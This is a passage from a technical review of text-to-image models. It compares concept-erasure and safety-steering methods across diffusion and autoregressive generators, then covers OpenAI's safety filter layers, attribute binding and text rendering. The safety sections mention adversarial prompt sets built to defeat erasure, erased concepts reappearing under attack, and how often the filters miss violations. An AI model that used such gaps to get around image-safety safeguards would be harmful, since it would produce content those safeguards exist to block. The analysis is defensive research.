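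But one failed intervention doesn't show that B has no effect. Huang's colour direction also seemed ineffective until it was applied to the whole sequence, and the anime feature in FLUX.1 worked only with a related prompt. The researchers should also vary B's strength and the tokens it is applied to, and try prompts such as "a street in winter". If B still has no effect, both models represent snow but don't use these two features in the same way to produce it.

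## Concept erasure and safety steering

Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it no longer generates a chosen concept, such as nudity, a brand or a painter's style, whereas switching a feature on or off affects one image at a time. Erasure is a demanding test of whether methods transfer between models, because researchers can count how many images contain the concept before and after the change and check whether unrelated images have got worse. Since 2025, several groups have tried to move erasure methods from diffusion models to autoregressive (AR) generators. Methods translated directly mostly damaged the images, and the changes made to fix them show which parts of the original methods relied on diffusion.

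### Negative guidance as a training target

The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, but anyone could disable it because the code and weights were public. For version 2.0, the developers retrained the model on filtered data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 inappropriate prompts. Version 2.0 still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

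Their own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), edits a finished model in 1,000 training steps and needs only the concept's name. It aims for a new distribution of images,

p_new(x) ∝ p(x) / p(c | x)^η

where p(c | x) is the probability that the concept c describes image x, and η sets the strength. Images that clearly show the concept become rarer. Bayes' rule turns p(c | x) into a ratio of the model's prompted and unprompted probabilities, and taking the slope of the logarithm gives a target for the noise prediction:

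target ε̂ = ε̂(zₜ, ∅) − η · [ε̂(zₜ, c) − ε̂(zₜ, ∅)]

This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. A frozen copy of the model calculates the target, and a second copy learns to predict it when the prompt is c. If a user later asks for the concept, the edited model moves the picture away from it. The frozen copy makes both of its predictions from the same noisy latent zₜ, which matters for AR models.

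The effect also depends on which weights the researchers train. Training only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and mostly preserved other painters' styles. Training the other layers (ESD-u) weakened his style regardless of the prompt, which is better suited to erasing nudity because nudity often appears in images when the prompt doesn't mention it. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) also reports that ESD-x preserves other concepts better.

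Gandikota and colleagues were too optimistic when they wrote that users could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites later analyses in which erased concepts stayed dormant in the model and reappeared under attack. Successful erasure therefore shows that researchers can control the output, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

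### Why the direct translation fails on image tokens

In *EAR*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first tried ESD on randomly chosen patches in the raster-order model Janus-Pro. Parts of the images collapsed, and erasing "nudity" had no effect on prompts with the word "naked". They attribute these failures to three differences from Stable Diffusion: Janus-Pro has no separate cross-attention, it generates images patch by patch, and its language model distinguishes near-synonyms more finely than CLIP does.

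The diffusion transformer FLUX.1 also uses joint attention instead of cross-attention, so the lack of cross-attention isn't specific to autoregressive models. ESD is not very effective on FLUX.1 either. In *Steering Fields* (Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues, 2026), it reduced nudity detections only from 70.67% to 41.93% on Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to defeat erasure. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from moving to newer transformers of any kind.

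To adapt ESD, Fan and colleagues replaced the empty prompt with a substitute concept and summed the loss over windows of consecutive tokens. They skipped windows where the loss was small, since most of those patches are unrelated to the concept. The best window was 100 tokens for nudity, 48 for churches and 24 for Van Gogh's style. Erasure reduced churches from 100% of test images to 11% and Van Gogh's style from 100% to 8%. The number of prompts that produced nudity fell from 888 to 382 out of 1,539, but FID (lower is better) nearly doubled, from 25.37 to 50.42.

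Counts like these can also hide failures to follow the prompt. For some unusual prompts, Janus-Pro produced nearly the same picture every time, before and after erasure: a blue sky above a dark silhouette. A nudity detector would count that picture as safe.

Shakibania and colleagues traced the main problem to the way the target is built. In a direct translation, the frozen model generates one sequence of image tokens, a, with the concept prompt and another, b, with the empty prompt. The target for the next token's logits is then

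target ℓ = ℓ(b, ∅) − η · [ℓ(a, c) − ℓ(b, ∅)]

At position 300, one sequence might be partway through a shoulder and the other partway through a tree. Most of the difference between their logits would then come from this mismatch, and training on it would disturb far more than the concept. ESD avoids this problem in Stable Diffusion because both predictions describe the same noisy picture. The autoregressive translation copied ESD's formula without preserving that shared context.

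Their method, OBLIVIATE, restores the context by using the concept sequence for both predictions:

target ℓ = ℓ(a, ∅) − η · [ℓ(a, c) − ℓ(a, ∅)]

Suppose the next token can show either skin or fabric. The two are equally likely under the empty prompt, and the concept prompt raises the logit for skin by 1, so the original model samples skin 73% of the time with the concept prompt. With η = 2, the target logit for skin is 2 below the logit for fabric, so the edited model should sample skin only 12% of the time.

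OBLIVIATE also trains on the whole sequence at once. A transformer that already has all the tokens can compute predictions for every position in a single pass, so each update can use hundreds of targets. When the group erased the Coca-Cola brand from Liquid, updates on isolated tokens had no effect in the first 40 steps, while updates on whole sequences took effect within 20 steps.

The remaining change concerns the loss. One could pick the most likely target token and train the model to predict it, but many image tokens look nearly alike, and this would penalise good alternatives. OBLIVIATE instead compares complete probability distributions by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the N positions:

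loss = (1/N) · Σₖ KL(p_target,ₖ ‖ p_edited,ₖ)

In Liquid, this mainly protected image quality. Training on single target tokens removed nudity almost as well overall, and slightly better on one of four benchmarks, but resulted in an FID of 23.24 instead of 15.41.

### Results on Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro

Shakibania and colleagues tested OBLIVIATE on three raster-order models, including Emu3-Gen, the image-generation version of Emu3. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the concept, before and after erasure. The last row gives FID before and after erasing nudity. T2I-RiskyPrompt is a human-checked benchmark.

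| | Liquid | Emu3-Gen | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 91.58 → 3.15 | 82.10 → 11.57 | 55.79 → 1.05 |
| Nudity, T2I-RiskyPrompt | 45.82 → 3.73 | 45.91 → 4.97 | 62.08 → 18.11 |
| Gore | 87.65 → 39.06 | 86.94 → 56.78 | 94.74 → 77.83 |
| Coca-Cola brand | 94.60 → 5.22 | 98.74 → 4.14 | 87.77 → 0.18 |
| FID | 14.24 → 15.41 | 12.14 → 15.33 | 12.39 → 12.31 |

The Ring-A-Bell percentages fit a set of 95 prompts, so the fall from 91.58% to 3.15% in Liquid probably means 87 images before and 3 after. That is a large effect, but a difference of one or two percentage points between methods on this benchmark would be only one or two images.

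Negative guidance transferred to all three models, but its settings transferred less well. The group used η = 2 for Liquid, 1 for Emu3-Gen and 10 for Janus-Pro. In Emu3-Gen, raising η from 1 to 2 reduced nudity further but worsened FID from 15.33 to 25.62.

Success also depended on the concept and the words that described it. Gore was much harder to remove than a logo, perhaps because it can take so many forms. For nudity, a long prompt that covered related ideas worked best. In Emu3-Gen, detections averaged 4.76% over four benchmarks with the long prompt and 27.78% with a short one. This fits Fan and colleagues' observation that a language model can separate "nudity" from "naked". But more words didn't always help. In the same model, the phrase "Coca-Cola logo" left detections of the brand at 4.14%, whereas a detailed description of the white lettering on a red background left them at 91.19%.

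Shakibania and colleagues compared their own method, OBLIVIATE, directly with EAR on Janus-Pro. Using EAR's published weights for nudity, they measured detections of 11.58% on Ring-A-Bell, compared with 1.05% for OBLIVIATE. EAR's FID was 31.63. When they trained EAR to remove Coca-Cola, detections fell only from 87.77% to 85.61%. Since they ran both methods, they may have tuned OBLIVIATE better, but the loss of image quality with EAR matches what its developers reported.

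Erasing several concepts together is still difficult. Merging separate erasures in Janus-Pro kept the average detection rate at zero for one or two object classes, but the rate rose to 12.20% for three, 25.05% for four and 47.56% for five. The model's GenEval score for simple scenes fell from 79.38 to about 75.

### Errors that grow from scale to scale

A next-scale generator has a similar problem at the level of whole token maps. In *Closing the Safety Gap*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first trained the 2-billion-parameter Infinity model to respond to a concept prompt with the tokens it would produce for a neutral prompt, one scale at a time. A small error in a coarse map changed the context for the next map, and the errors built up until the image collapsed.

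The repair by Zhong and colleagues gives the edited model coarser maps that the original model generated from the neutral prompt, so the edited model only has to learn to ignore the concept in the text. They also tried maps from the concept prompt, which reduced the collapse but didn't prevent it. OBLIVIATE uses the concept sequence successfully. The two results are compatible because OBLIVIATE also calculates its target from that sequence, while Zhong and colleagues still took their target from the neutral one. In both designs, it seems to matter that the prediction and its target follow the same image tokens.

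The full method, S-VARE, adds a loss suited to Infinity, which predicts each token as a string of bits. This loss skips any token with fewer than a quarter of its bits wrong, because Infinity was trained to tolerate errors of that size. Another loss keeps the model's outputs for neutral prompts unchanged. On prompts that explicitly asked for nudity, detections of sensitive body parts fell from 158 to 5, while FID rose only from 31.1 to 32.8. The edit also removed more than necessary, as detections of harmless parts such as feet fell from 112 to 57.

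Zhong and colleagues also adapted ESD to Infinity, which allows a rough test of whether a finding from Stable Diffusion transfers. In Stable Diffusion, training the cross-attention layers did less damage to other concepts. In Infinity, a classifier recognised 76.0% of other objects before any edit. After churches were erased, it recognised 58.1% with the cross-attention version of ESD, 50.3% with the other version and 75.7% with S-VARE. The ESD results point in the same direction as the Stable Diffusion finding, but both versions also trained the feed-forward layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate cross-attention as cleanly as the original did.

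The adapted ESD was at a disadvantage, however, because its loss subtracts probabilities, whereas OBLIVIATE subtracts logits. Suppose a bit has a probability of 0.9 under the concept prompt and 0.3 under the neutral one. With η = 1, the adapted formula gives a target of 0.3 − (0.9 − 0.3) = −0.3, which no model can produce because probabilities can't be negative. Subtracting logits and converting back to a probability gives about 0.02. Zhong and colleagues noticed that subtracting probabilities often made generation collapse, but they attributed this to the difference between diffusion and Infinity. A better adaptation of ESD might have performed considerably better.

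UCE, which calculates new attention weights directly instead of training them, left 122 of the 158 sensitive detections in Infinity. This failure is also weak evidence about autoregression, because UCE failed on FLUX.1, a diffusion model, too. Facchiano and colleagues found that it had no benefit there on Ring-A-Bell, with detections of 72.25% compared with 70.67% in the unedited model. The method evidently struggles outside the older U-Nets, whether or not the new model uses diffusion.

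### Removal and image quality in LoCo's comparison

Jiang and colleagues compared more methods on the 8-billion-parameter Infinity and on HunyuanImage 3.0, using the I2P prompts. Their own method, LoCo, either fine-tunes the model at the positions that draw most on a concept's words or swaps in neutral text there. They also made their own adaptations of ESD and two other diffusion methods, MACE and EraseAnything. CAT is Chrabąszcz and colleagues' method. The table gives the number of detections, with FID from the nudity test.

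| Method | Infinity: nudity | Infinity: violence | Infinity: FID | Hunyuan: nudity | Hunyuan: violence | Hunyuan: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 211 | 1,282 | 29.32 | 652 | 1,066 | 26.35 |
| ESD, adapted | 144 | 845 | 32.14 | 326 | 682 | 29.14 |
| EraseAnything, adapted | 118 | 684 | 30.85 | 244 | 520 | 27.65 |
| MACE, adapted | 103 | 612 | 31.05 | 198 | 458 | 28.20 |
| EAR | 163 | 687 | 94.99 | 239 | 615 | 88.46 |
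| S-VARE | 82 | 384 | 30.14 | 151 | 366 | 27.83 |
| LoCo, fine-tuning | 75 | 306 | 29.90 | 112 | 298 | 26.88 |
| LoCo, text swap | 55 | 251 | 52.42 | 80 | 245 | 48.32 |
| CAT | 25 | 300 | 170.73 | 48 | 274 | 125.60 |

CAT removes the most nudity from Infinity but ruins the images. The model's CLIP score, which measures how well images match ordinary captions, drops from 31.40 to 13.09. Nudity detections mean little without such quality measures, because a model that ignored every prompt and drew a clothed figure would also produce few detections. LoCo's fine-tuning and S-VARE give the best results when both are considered. They differ by seven detections, which is too few to show which is better from one training run.

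Jiang and colleagues' figures for CAT differ greatly from those of its developers, Chrabąszcz and colleagues, who tested it on Infinity with their own prompts. The developers report that unsafe images fell from 31.74% to 4.78%, while the CLIP score hardly changed, from 0.33 to 0.32. Several of their less successful settings lowered the score to between 0.08 and 0.18, which includes the range that Jiang and colleagues observed. Poorly chosen settings may therefore explain the collapse. Jiang and colleagues also describe CAT as fine-tuning, although it alters the generator's activations as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

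The figures for the diffusion methods need similar caution. The adapted ESD uses the same subtraction of probabilities as Zhong and colleagues' version, but it removed only 32% of nudity detections here, compared with 87% in their test of ESD-u. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Zhong and colleagues used a smaller model and prompts that asked for nudity explicitly, but the higher figure is a reason not to conclude that ESD fails on next-scale models in general. Jiang and colleagues gave their adaptations the same neutral token maps that S-VARE uses. This was fair to the baselines, but it means that the table compares repaired versions of the methods, not the originals. EAR, by contrast, was at a disadvantage because its developers built it for raster-order generation.

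The misclassification of HunyuanImage 3.0 makes its results here doubtful, and its nudity totals are also misleading. Of the 652 detections in the unedited HunyuanImage model, 482 fall into a category labelled "common", probably body parts that men and women share, compared with 20 of 211 in Infinity. Without that category, the adapted ESD reduces detections by about 32% in both models, and its apparent advantage on HunyuanImage disappears.

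### Steering while the image forms

Safety steering intervenes each time the model generates an image, without changing its weights. The simplest version, negative prompting, replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with an unwanted concept. This transfers easily to autoregressive generators because, at every step, the predictions for the prompt and the unwanted concept are both conditioned on the same image tokens generated so far, so the problem of mismatched sequences does not arise.

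Negative prompting is less effective than a good erasure method. In Shakibania and colleagues' tests on Liquid, it reduced detected nudity on Ring-A-Bell from 91.58% to 35.79%, compared with 3.15% for OBLIVIATE. They also adapted Safe Latent Diffusion, which adds a separate guidance term against unsafe concepts only where the prediction moves towards them. This left detections at 58.95%. On Janus-Pro, the adapted method lowered nudity on three benchmarks but raised it on I2P, from 14.39% to 20.31%.

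Safe Latent Diffusion compares better with erasure on Stable Diffusion, its original setting. Gandikota and colleagues judged it about as effective as ESD at removing nudity, although Materzyńska, Gandikota and colleagues rated ESD higher in a poster also titled *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. The wider gap on Liquid could come from the adaptation, OBLIVIATE's improvements over ESD, or differences between the models.

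Facchiano and colleagues' Steering Fields recalculates the direction at every denoising step. If v is the model's predicted movement from noise towards an image, the steered movement is

v* = v(prompt) + α · [v(wanted) − v(prompt)] − β · [v(unwanted) − v(prompt)]

with "clothed" as the wanted concept and "nude" as the unwanted one, for example. On FLUX.1 this lowered nudity on Ring-A-Bell from 70.67% to 37.32%, slightly below ESD's 41.93%. They tested the method only on FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, though one could write the same formula for next-token logits.

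CAT provides a more direct comparison, because Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran it on both Infinity and the diffusion transformer Z-Image. For each layer they average the activations over all tokens to get z̄, and then add the same shift to every token's activation z:

z′ = z + α · g · [T(z̄) − z̄]

T is a small network trained to turn activations from unsafe prompts into those from matching safe ones. The group trained it on pairs such as a prisoner bleeding in a real pillory and a tourist posing in a replica. The gate g is 1 if the average looks unsafe and 0 otherwise, so that harmless prompts are unaffected.

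They argue that a single linear direction can't capture safety, but in their results the older technique of adding a constant difference vector still worked in both model families. It cut unsafe images from 33.91% to 9.57% in Z-Image and from 31.74% to 12.17% in Infinity, while the CLIP score fell by only 0.01 in each. CAT did better, cutting unsafe images to 6.96% and 4.78%.

The best place to apply the steering differed more. The table gives the percentage of unsafe images after steering only the text encoder, only the image backbone, or both.

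| Part steered | Z-Image (diffusion) | Infinity (next-scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33.91 | 31.74 |
| Text encoder | 2.17 | 30.43 |
| Image backbone | 35.65 | 33.04 |
| Both | 6.96 | 4.78 |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that good steering needs both parts. That holds for Infinity, but in Z-Image, steering the text encoder alone gave the lowest rate. Someone who studied only Z-Image might have concluded that safety steering belongs in the text encoder, but steering only there would have achieved almost nothing in Infinity. The two tests also used different strengths and gates, so the architecture may not be the only cause of the difference.

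SAFREE is a steering method for diffusion models. According to *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026), it only refines the prompt's embedding, the vectors that represent its words. It should therefore be easy to run on an AR generator, which also turns the prompt into vectors. But Shakibania and colleagues mention SAFREE without testing it, and neither Zhong and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues include it in their comparisons. The weak effect of steering Infinity's text encoder is a reason to test SAFREE on AR generators before relying on it there.

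Sparse autoencoders offer a more selective approach. SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses them to find the features that respond to an unwanted concept in a diffusion model and suppresses those features during generation. No published work appears to have tested SAeUron on an AR image generator. This would probably require suppressing a feature at every image token, since Huang's colour direction in Janus-Pro worked reliably only when applied to the whole sequence.

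Most of the robustness tests on AR models reuse prompts designed to attack diffusion models. Zhong and colleagues did so because no equivalent existed for next-scale generators. S-VARE lowered the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 75.9% to 7.4%, but an attacker who adapted to the edited model might succeed more often. Shakibania and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their tests of OBLIVIATE.

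### OpenAI's filters and the possibility of hidden erasure

OpenAI describes safeguards around its closed generators. According to the system card for Images 2.0, classifiers first check the user's request and can refuse it. A safety reasoning model that can interpret text and images then checks the generator's input and the resulting image. To test these layers, OpenAI let the generator run on prompts designed to produce images that violate its policies, and measured which of the violating images each layer would have caught.

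| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by either (combined recall) | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Although recall was lower in thinking mode, harmful images that both layers missed made up almost the same share of all images in the two modes. OpenAI explains that the thinking model often turns a harmful request into a safe one, so fewer violations reach the filters.

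The card doesn't mention concept erasure, but that is weak evidence that OpenAI didn't use it. Other developers seem to consider it practical, since Shakibania and colleagues cite FLUX.2 as a release that already reflects erasure research. OpenAI needs it less than a company that publishes its weights, because users can't switch off OpenAI's filters. The 22.0% rate in instant mode shows that the generator could still produce at least some kinds of forbidden content. The published results combine all categories, so OpenAI could have erased one of them and left others intact.

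Outsiders can't tell whether a concept was erased from the generator just by seeing that it is missing from the images. If someone asks for a violent scene and receives a peaceful one, the generator may have lost the concept, the thinking model may have rewritten the request, or the training data may have contained few such scenes. An explicit refusal suggests a filter, but the concept could also have been erased from the generator. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to send the same unaltered prompt to the generator before and after any safety training, with the filters off.

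Even with access to the weights, it wouldn't be obvious which erasure method suits GPT-4o's generator. If the backbone predicts discrete tokens, OBLIVIATE's loss would apply directly. If it produces continuous tokens through a small diffusion head, there are no logits, but ESD's original subtraction could work on the head's predictions as long as the predictions being subtracted are conditioned on the same preceding tokens. None of these studies tested a two-stage hybrid with a diffusion decoder. In such a model, editing only the decoder might remove a painter's brushwork, but it would probably be less effective at removing an object, because the backbone's tokens would still specify the object.

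## Attribute binding and text rendering as behavioural evidence

Outsiders can collect the mistakes that OpenAI's image generators make, even though they cannot edit the models' weights. Given the prompt "a red cube and a blue ball", early versions of Stable Diffusion often swapped the two colours. This is a failure of attribute binding, which means attaching each property to the right object. They also misspelt most of the words they drew. GPT-4o does much better at both, but this would show that it generates images in a different way only if diffusion itself caused the errors.

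### Why Stable Diffusion attaches colours to the wrong objects

Colour swaps often occur together with neglect, in which an object is missing from the image. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) traced neglect to cross-attention. Each image position divides its attention among the words of the prompt. An object word such as "cat" may receive little attention at every position, and the cat is then missing from the image.

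Their method corrects this while the picture forms. During the first half of the denoising steps, it computes an attention map A for each object word s and then a loss:

loss = max over s of [1 − max over positions p of A_s(p)]

It then shifts the latent slightly to lower the loss. If the attention weights peak at 0.7 for "bowl" and 0.2 for "cat", the loss of 0.8 comes entirely from "cat", so this step strengthens attention to "cat".

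In a study comparing Attend-and-Excite with plain Stable Diffusion and two alternatives, 65 people chose Attend-and-Excite in 91% of answers for prompts with two animals and 77% for prompts with two coloured objects. Colours improved even though the loss ignores them. Chefer and colleagues explain that the text encoder has already mixed "blue" into the vector for "cat", so more attention to the cat also brings in its colour. The result shows that stronger attention can repair a picture, but not that weak attention caused every swapped colour. The study also measured people's preferences, not the number of swaps.

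Mixing words can also cause errors. *Magnet* (2024) explains that in CLIP, the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, each word can draw only on the words to its left. In "a green bag and a red apple", the vector for "apple" can pick up some green, but the vector for "bag" cannot pick up any red. *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) shows the effect with this prompt. The words "a red apple" alone produced a normal apple, but when their vectors came from the longer prompt, large green regions appeared. The same paper also attributes errors to inaccurate attention. In one picture, the attention map for "bird" covered a bear's mouth, and the bear grew something like a beak.

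Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, tested how much of the problem lies in the text encoder. They froze the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained only the text vectors for each prompt on good pictures of the scene. The colour score, assigned by a question-answering model, rose from 0.36 to 0.75, so the U-Net can evidently bind colours given suitable vectors. Vectors fitted to pictures of one scene might contain details that no encoder could derive from the prompt, so a second experiment is more convincing. It added a single linear layer after the encoder, shared by all prompts, which raised the colour score by about 16 points in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 20 points in SDXL.

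CLIP retains at least some information about which colour belongs to which object. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested whether CLIP could choose between a correct caption and one with the colours swapped. On three sets of synthetic scenes, it was right 50% to 56% of the time, which is close to chance. But a linear probe on the text vector alone identified each object's colour almost perfectly. The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe still reached 85% accuracy on text encoders that the researchers had trained to ignore binding. Even so, the paper's conclusion agrees with *ORCA* (2026), which argues that the information is misaligned with the visual side rather than missing.

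*ORCA* also notes that binding errors persist in diffusion models that add T5, a text encoder from a language model. Zarei and colleagues found that T5 mixes up attributes less often than CLIP, yet their linear layer also raised the colour score of PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer that uses T5, by 14 points. A better encoder helps but is not enough by itself. None of these causes depends on denoising, so an autoregressive generator that read its prompts through CLIP could make the same errors, and a diffusion model with a better-aligned encoder could avoid them.

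### Why generators misspell words

Before text reaches a text encoder such as CLIP or T5, a tokenizer replaces each common word, or each piece of a rarer one, with a number. The encoder gets one number for "street" and has to learn indirectly that the word contains two t's and two e's. An image generator that relies on such an encoder may therefore have the information that a sign should say "street" but not which letters to draw. Chat models also receive these numbers instead of letters, but they train on so much text that they can usually spell.

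The other cause is lossy compression. In SDXL, one latent position covers 8 by 8 pixels, so a 16-by-16-pixel letter occupies four positions. In LlamaGen, the same letter may occupy a single token, and one codebook entry has to represent its shape, font, colour and background. This fits the 49% character error rate that Lin and colleagues measured for LlamaGen's tokenizer.

These causes should produce different errors. Compression deforms small letters in any word, and the errors should disappear when the same word is drawn larger. A text encoder that doesn't capture a word's spelling would more often lead to crisp letters in the wrong order, at any size and mainly in rare words and names. Comparing the two kinds of error could help show whether a fault lies in the text encoder or the decoder. It would not show whether the generator uses diffusion or autoregression, because both can use either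 sort of encoder and a coarse or a fine decoder.

### Binding scores in 2025

If the type of generator largely determined binding, scores would cluster by type. GenEval tests binding with prompts that give two objects different colours. An object detector looks for the objects and CLIP checks their colours. Yan and colleagues tabulated scores for GPT-4o and 22 other models in April 2025. The table below lists some of their binding scores, where 1 is perfect.

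| Model | Label given by Yan and colleagues | Binding score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion | 0.06 |
| SDXL | Diffusion | 0.23 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | Diffusion | 0.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Diffusion | 0.47 |
| LlamaGen | Autoregressive | 0.04 |
| Emu3-Gen | Autoregressive | 0.21 |
| Janus-Pro | Autoregressive | 0.66 |
| HiDream-I1 | Autoregressive | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | Unknown | 0.61 |

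These labels make GPT-4o seem to belong with the autoregressive models, because no model labelled as diffusion scores above 0.47, but the label for HiDream-I1 is wrong. According to its developer's report, *HiDream-I1* (2025), it is a diffusion transformer trained with flow matching, and the full version takes about 50 denoising steps. Yan and colleagues may have classified it by its text encoders, which include the language model Llama 3.1.

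The apparent pattern disappears when HiDream-I1 is correctly labelled as a diffusion model. Diffusion models then range from 0.05 to 0.72 and the others from 0.04 to 0.66, so GPT-4o's score fits either group. Across all the models with a binding score, the original labels give an average of 0.32 for autoregressive models and 0.27 for diffusion models. The correction reverses the order, with autoregressive models averaging 0.28 and diffusion models 0.32. The autoregressive group also includes Show-o and JanusFlow, which Yan and colleagues mark as partly diffusion in another table.

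In *Infinity and Beyond*, Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues (2025) ran six open models through the same procedure, avoiding the problem of combining scores from different teams. On GenEval's binding test, the next-scale generator Infinity scored 0.59 with 2 billion parameters and 0.77 with 8 billion, while FLUX.1 Dev, with 12 billion, scored 0.47. The researchers suggest that Infinity may benefit from building each scale on the structure of the previous ones.

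Their other benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, gives little support to this idea. The smaller Infinity model and FLUX.1 Dev scored almost the same on colour binding (0.741 and 0.746). The larger Infinity model still scored higher, at 0.827, but a difference that depends this much on model size and benchmark is weak evidence about architecture. The models also differ in training data and text encoders. PixArt-α, which uses a T5 encoder as Infinity does, had the lowest GenEval binding score of the six, 0.09.

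### Newer benchmarks and rarer errors

GenEval has become less reliable as generators have improved. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of pictures from eight models. GenEval's overall score was 3 points below the human score for SDXL, but nearly 18 points below it for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. GenEval's detector was trained on an older set of photographs and, for example, mistook BAGEL's dining table for a bench. *EPIC* (2026) describes similar disagreements, including some about colours, in which GPT-5.5 accepted pictures that GenEval had marked wrong. Part of the gap between any two models in the 2025 table may therefore come from the scoring.

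When people judge the images, the old benchmark no longer separates the leading models. With more detailed prompts, two diffusion models (FLUX.1 Dev and Qwen-Image), a hybrid (BAGEL) and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image all scored between 94.8% and 96.7%.

Kamath and colleagues therefore built a harder benchmark with 800 prompts, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Each prompt contains three to ten elements (objects, attributes, counts and relations), and a picture is marked correct only if all of them are right. With rewritten prompts, people judged 35.8% of Qwen-Image's pictures correct, 32.3% of Gemini's, 29.5% of FLUX.1 Dev's and 22.3% of BAGEL's. These percentages are consistent with about 400 pictures per model, so Qwen-Image's lead over Gemini could be chance. Many of the remaining attribute errors were binding errors, but the models had more trouble with counting,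 spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing".

Text rendering has followed the same course. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* that GPT-4o produced cleaner posters and documents than Gemini 2.0 Flash and specialised models. They compared only a handful of pictures and declined to guess the architecture, noting that data and scale also matter. Since then, open diffusion models such as Qwen-Image have also become known for accurate lettering, so legible text no longer suggests an autoregressive generator.

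The most recent scores come from *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a benchmark of 801 very hard prompts. Its text category includes printing twelve rhyming lines that all end in "-ation". The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which a picture meets every condition.

| System | Strict text score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing a web page | 65.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.2 |
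| Nano Banana Pro | 41.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 30.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 20.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 11.4 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 10.1 |
| FLUX.2 pro | 7.1 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 1.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.0 |

GPT-Image-1 is the only OpenAI model here that the company's "autoregressive" label applies to. It scores about 4 points higher than the diffusion model FLUX.2 pro, a difference of about four tasks if the nine categories are roughly equal in size. OpenAI's models differ from one another by up to 20 points.

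This category evidently tests planning and rule-following as much as spelling, so Qwen-Image's score of zero doesn't mean that it cannot spell. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, failed a third of the tasks even though it wrote a web page for each one and the browser drew the letters correctly. The scoring also drops tasks in which the checking model cannot read or locate what it needs, so a model's least legible text may not count against it.

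Rare errors are also harder to study. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a generator makes twice as many errors in the lower half of its pictures as in the upper half. With error rates of 10% and 20%, about 200 pictures per condition give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With rates of 1% and 2%, the same test needs about 2,300 per condition. Harder prompts raise the error rate, but the errors may be of a different kind, such as a failure to produce twelve rhymes.

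### Reasoning before drawing

The second row of the table also shows how much a language model can change the result without any change to the image generator. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's text score rose from 30.4 to 62.2, and its score on tasks that require a calculation rose from 6.5 to 55.8. On spatial tasks, where words help less, the strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. The effect also depends on the rewriter, since PromptEnhancer slightly lowered the text score.

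The thinking mode OpenAI introduced with Images 2.0 provides this kind of help. If a user asks for a sign with a difficult name, the language model can look up the spelling and pass it to the generator letter by letter. A correct sign therefore doesn't show how well the generator can spell the name without help.

Diffusion systems use the same approach. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) puts a reasoning agent in front of a diffusion transformer. *VisionDirector* (2025) runs Qwen-Image in a loop, with four pictures per round and up to six rounds of correction, and scores 0.94 on GenEval. Kamath and colleagues obtained an automatic score of 0.81 for Qwen-Image alone. Selection by itself can hide most errors. If a generator swaps colours in 20% of its pictures and a perfect checker picks the best of four, the chosen picture is wrong only 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time.

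This affects even the 2025 scores. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o through ChatGPT, where a chat model may have reworded the prompts, so the score of 0.61 describes the whole product rather than the image generator alone.

A useful test needs a task that is hard to draw but trivial to plan. Random strings of letters work well because a language model cannot guess them from context or simplify them. A grid of tiles in specified colours is similar. Researchers should also turn reasoning off where the product allows it, though a provider may still rewrite prompts without telling the user.

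### Errors that follow the order of generation

Total error rates are weak evidence about mechanism, but the pattern of errors, such as where they occur in the image, might be more informative. Suppose the prompt asks for ten random six-letter strings, one below the other. In a raster-order generator, each mistake becomes context for the rows below, so errors may increase towards the bottom, where the generator may also run out of room. Nothing built into a diffusion model would make it do worse in the last row.

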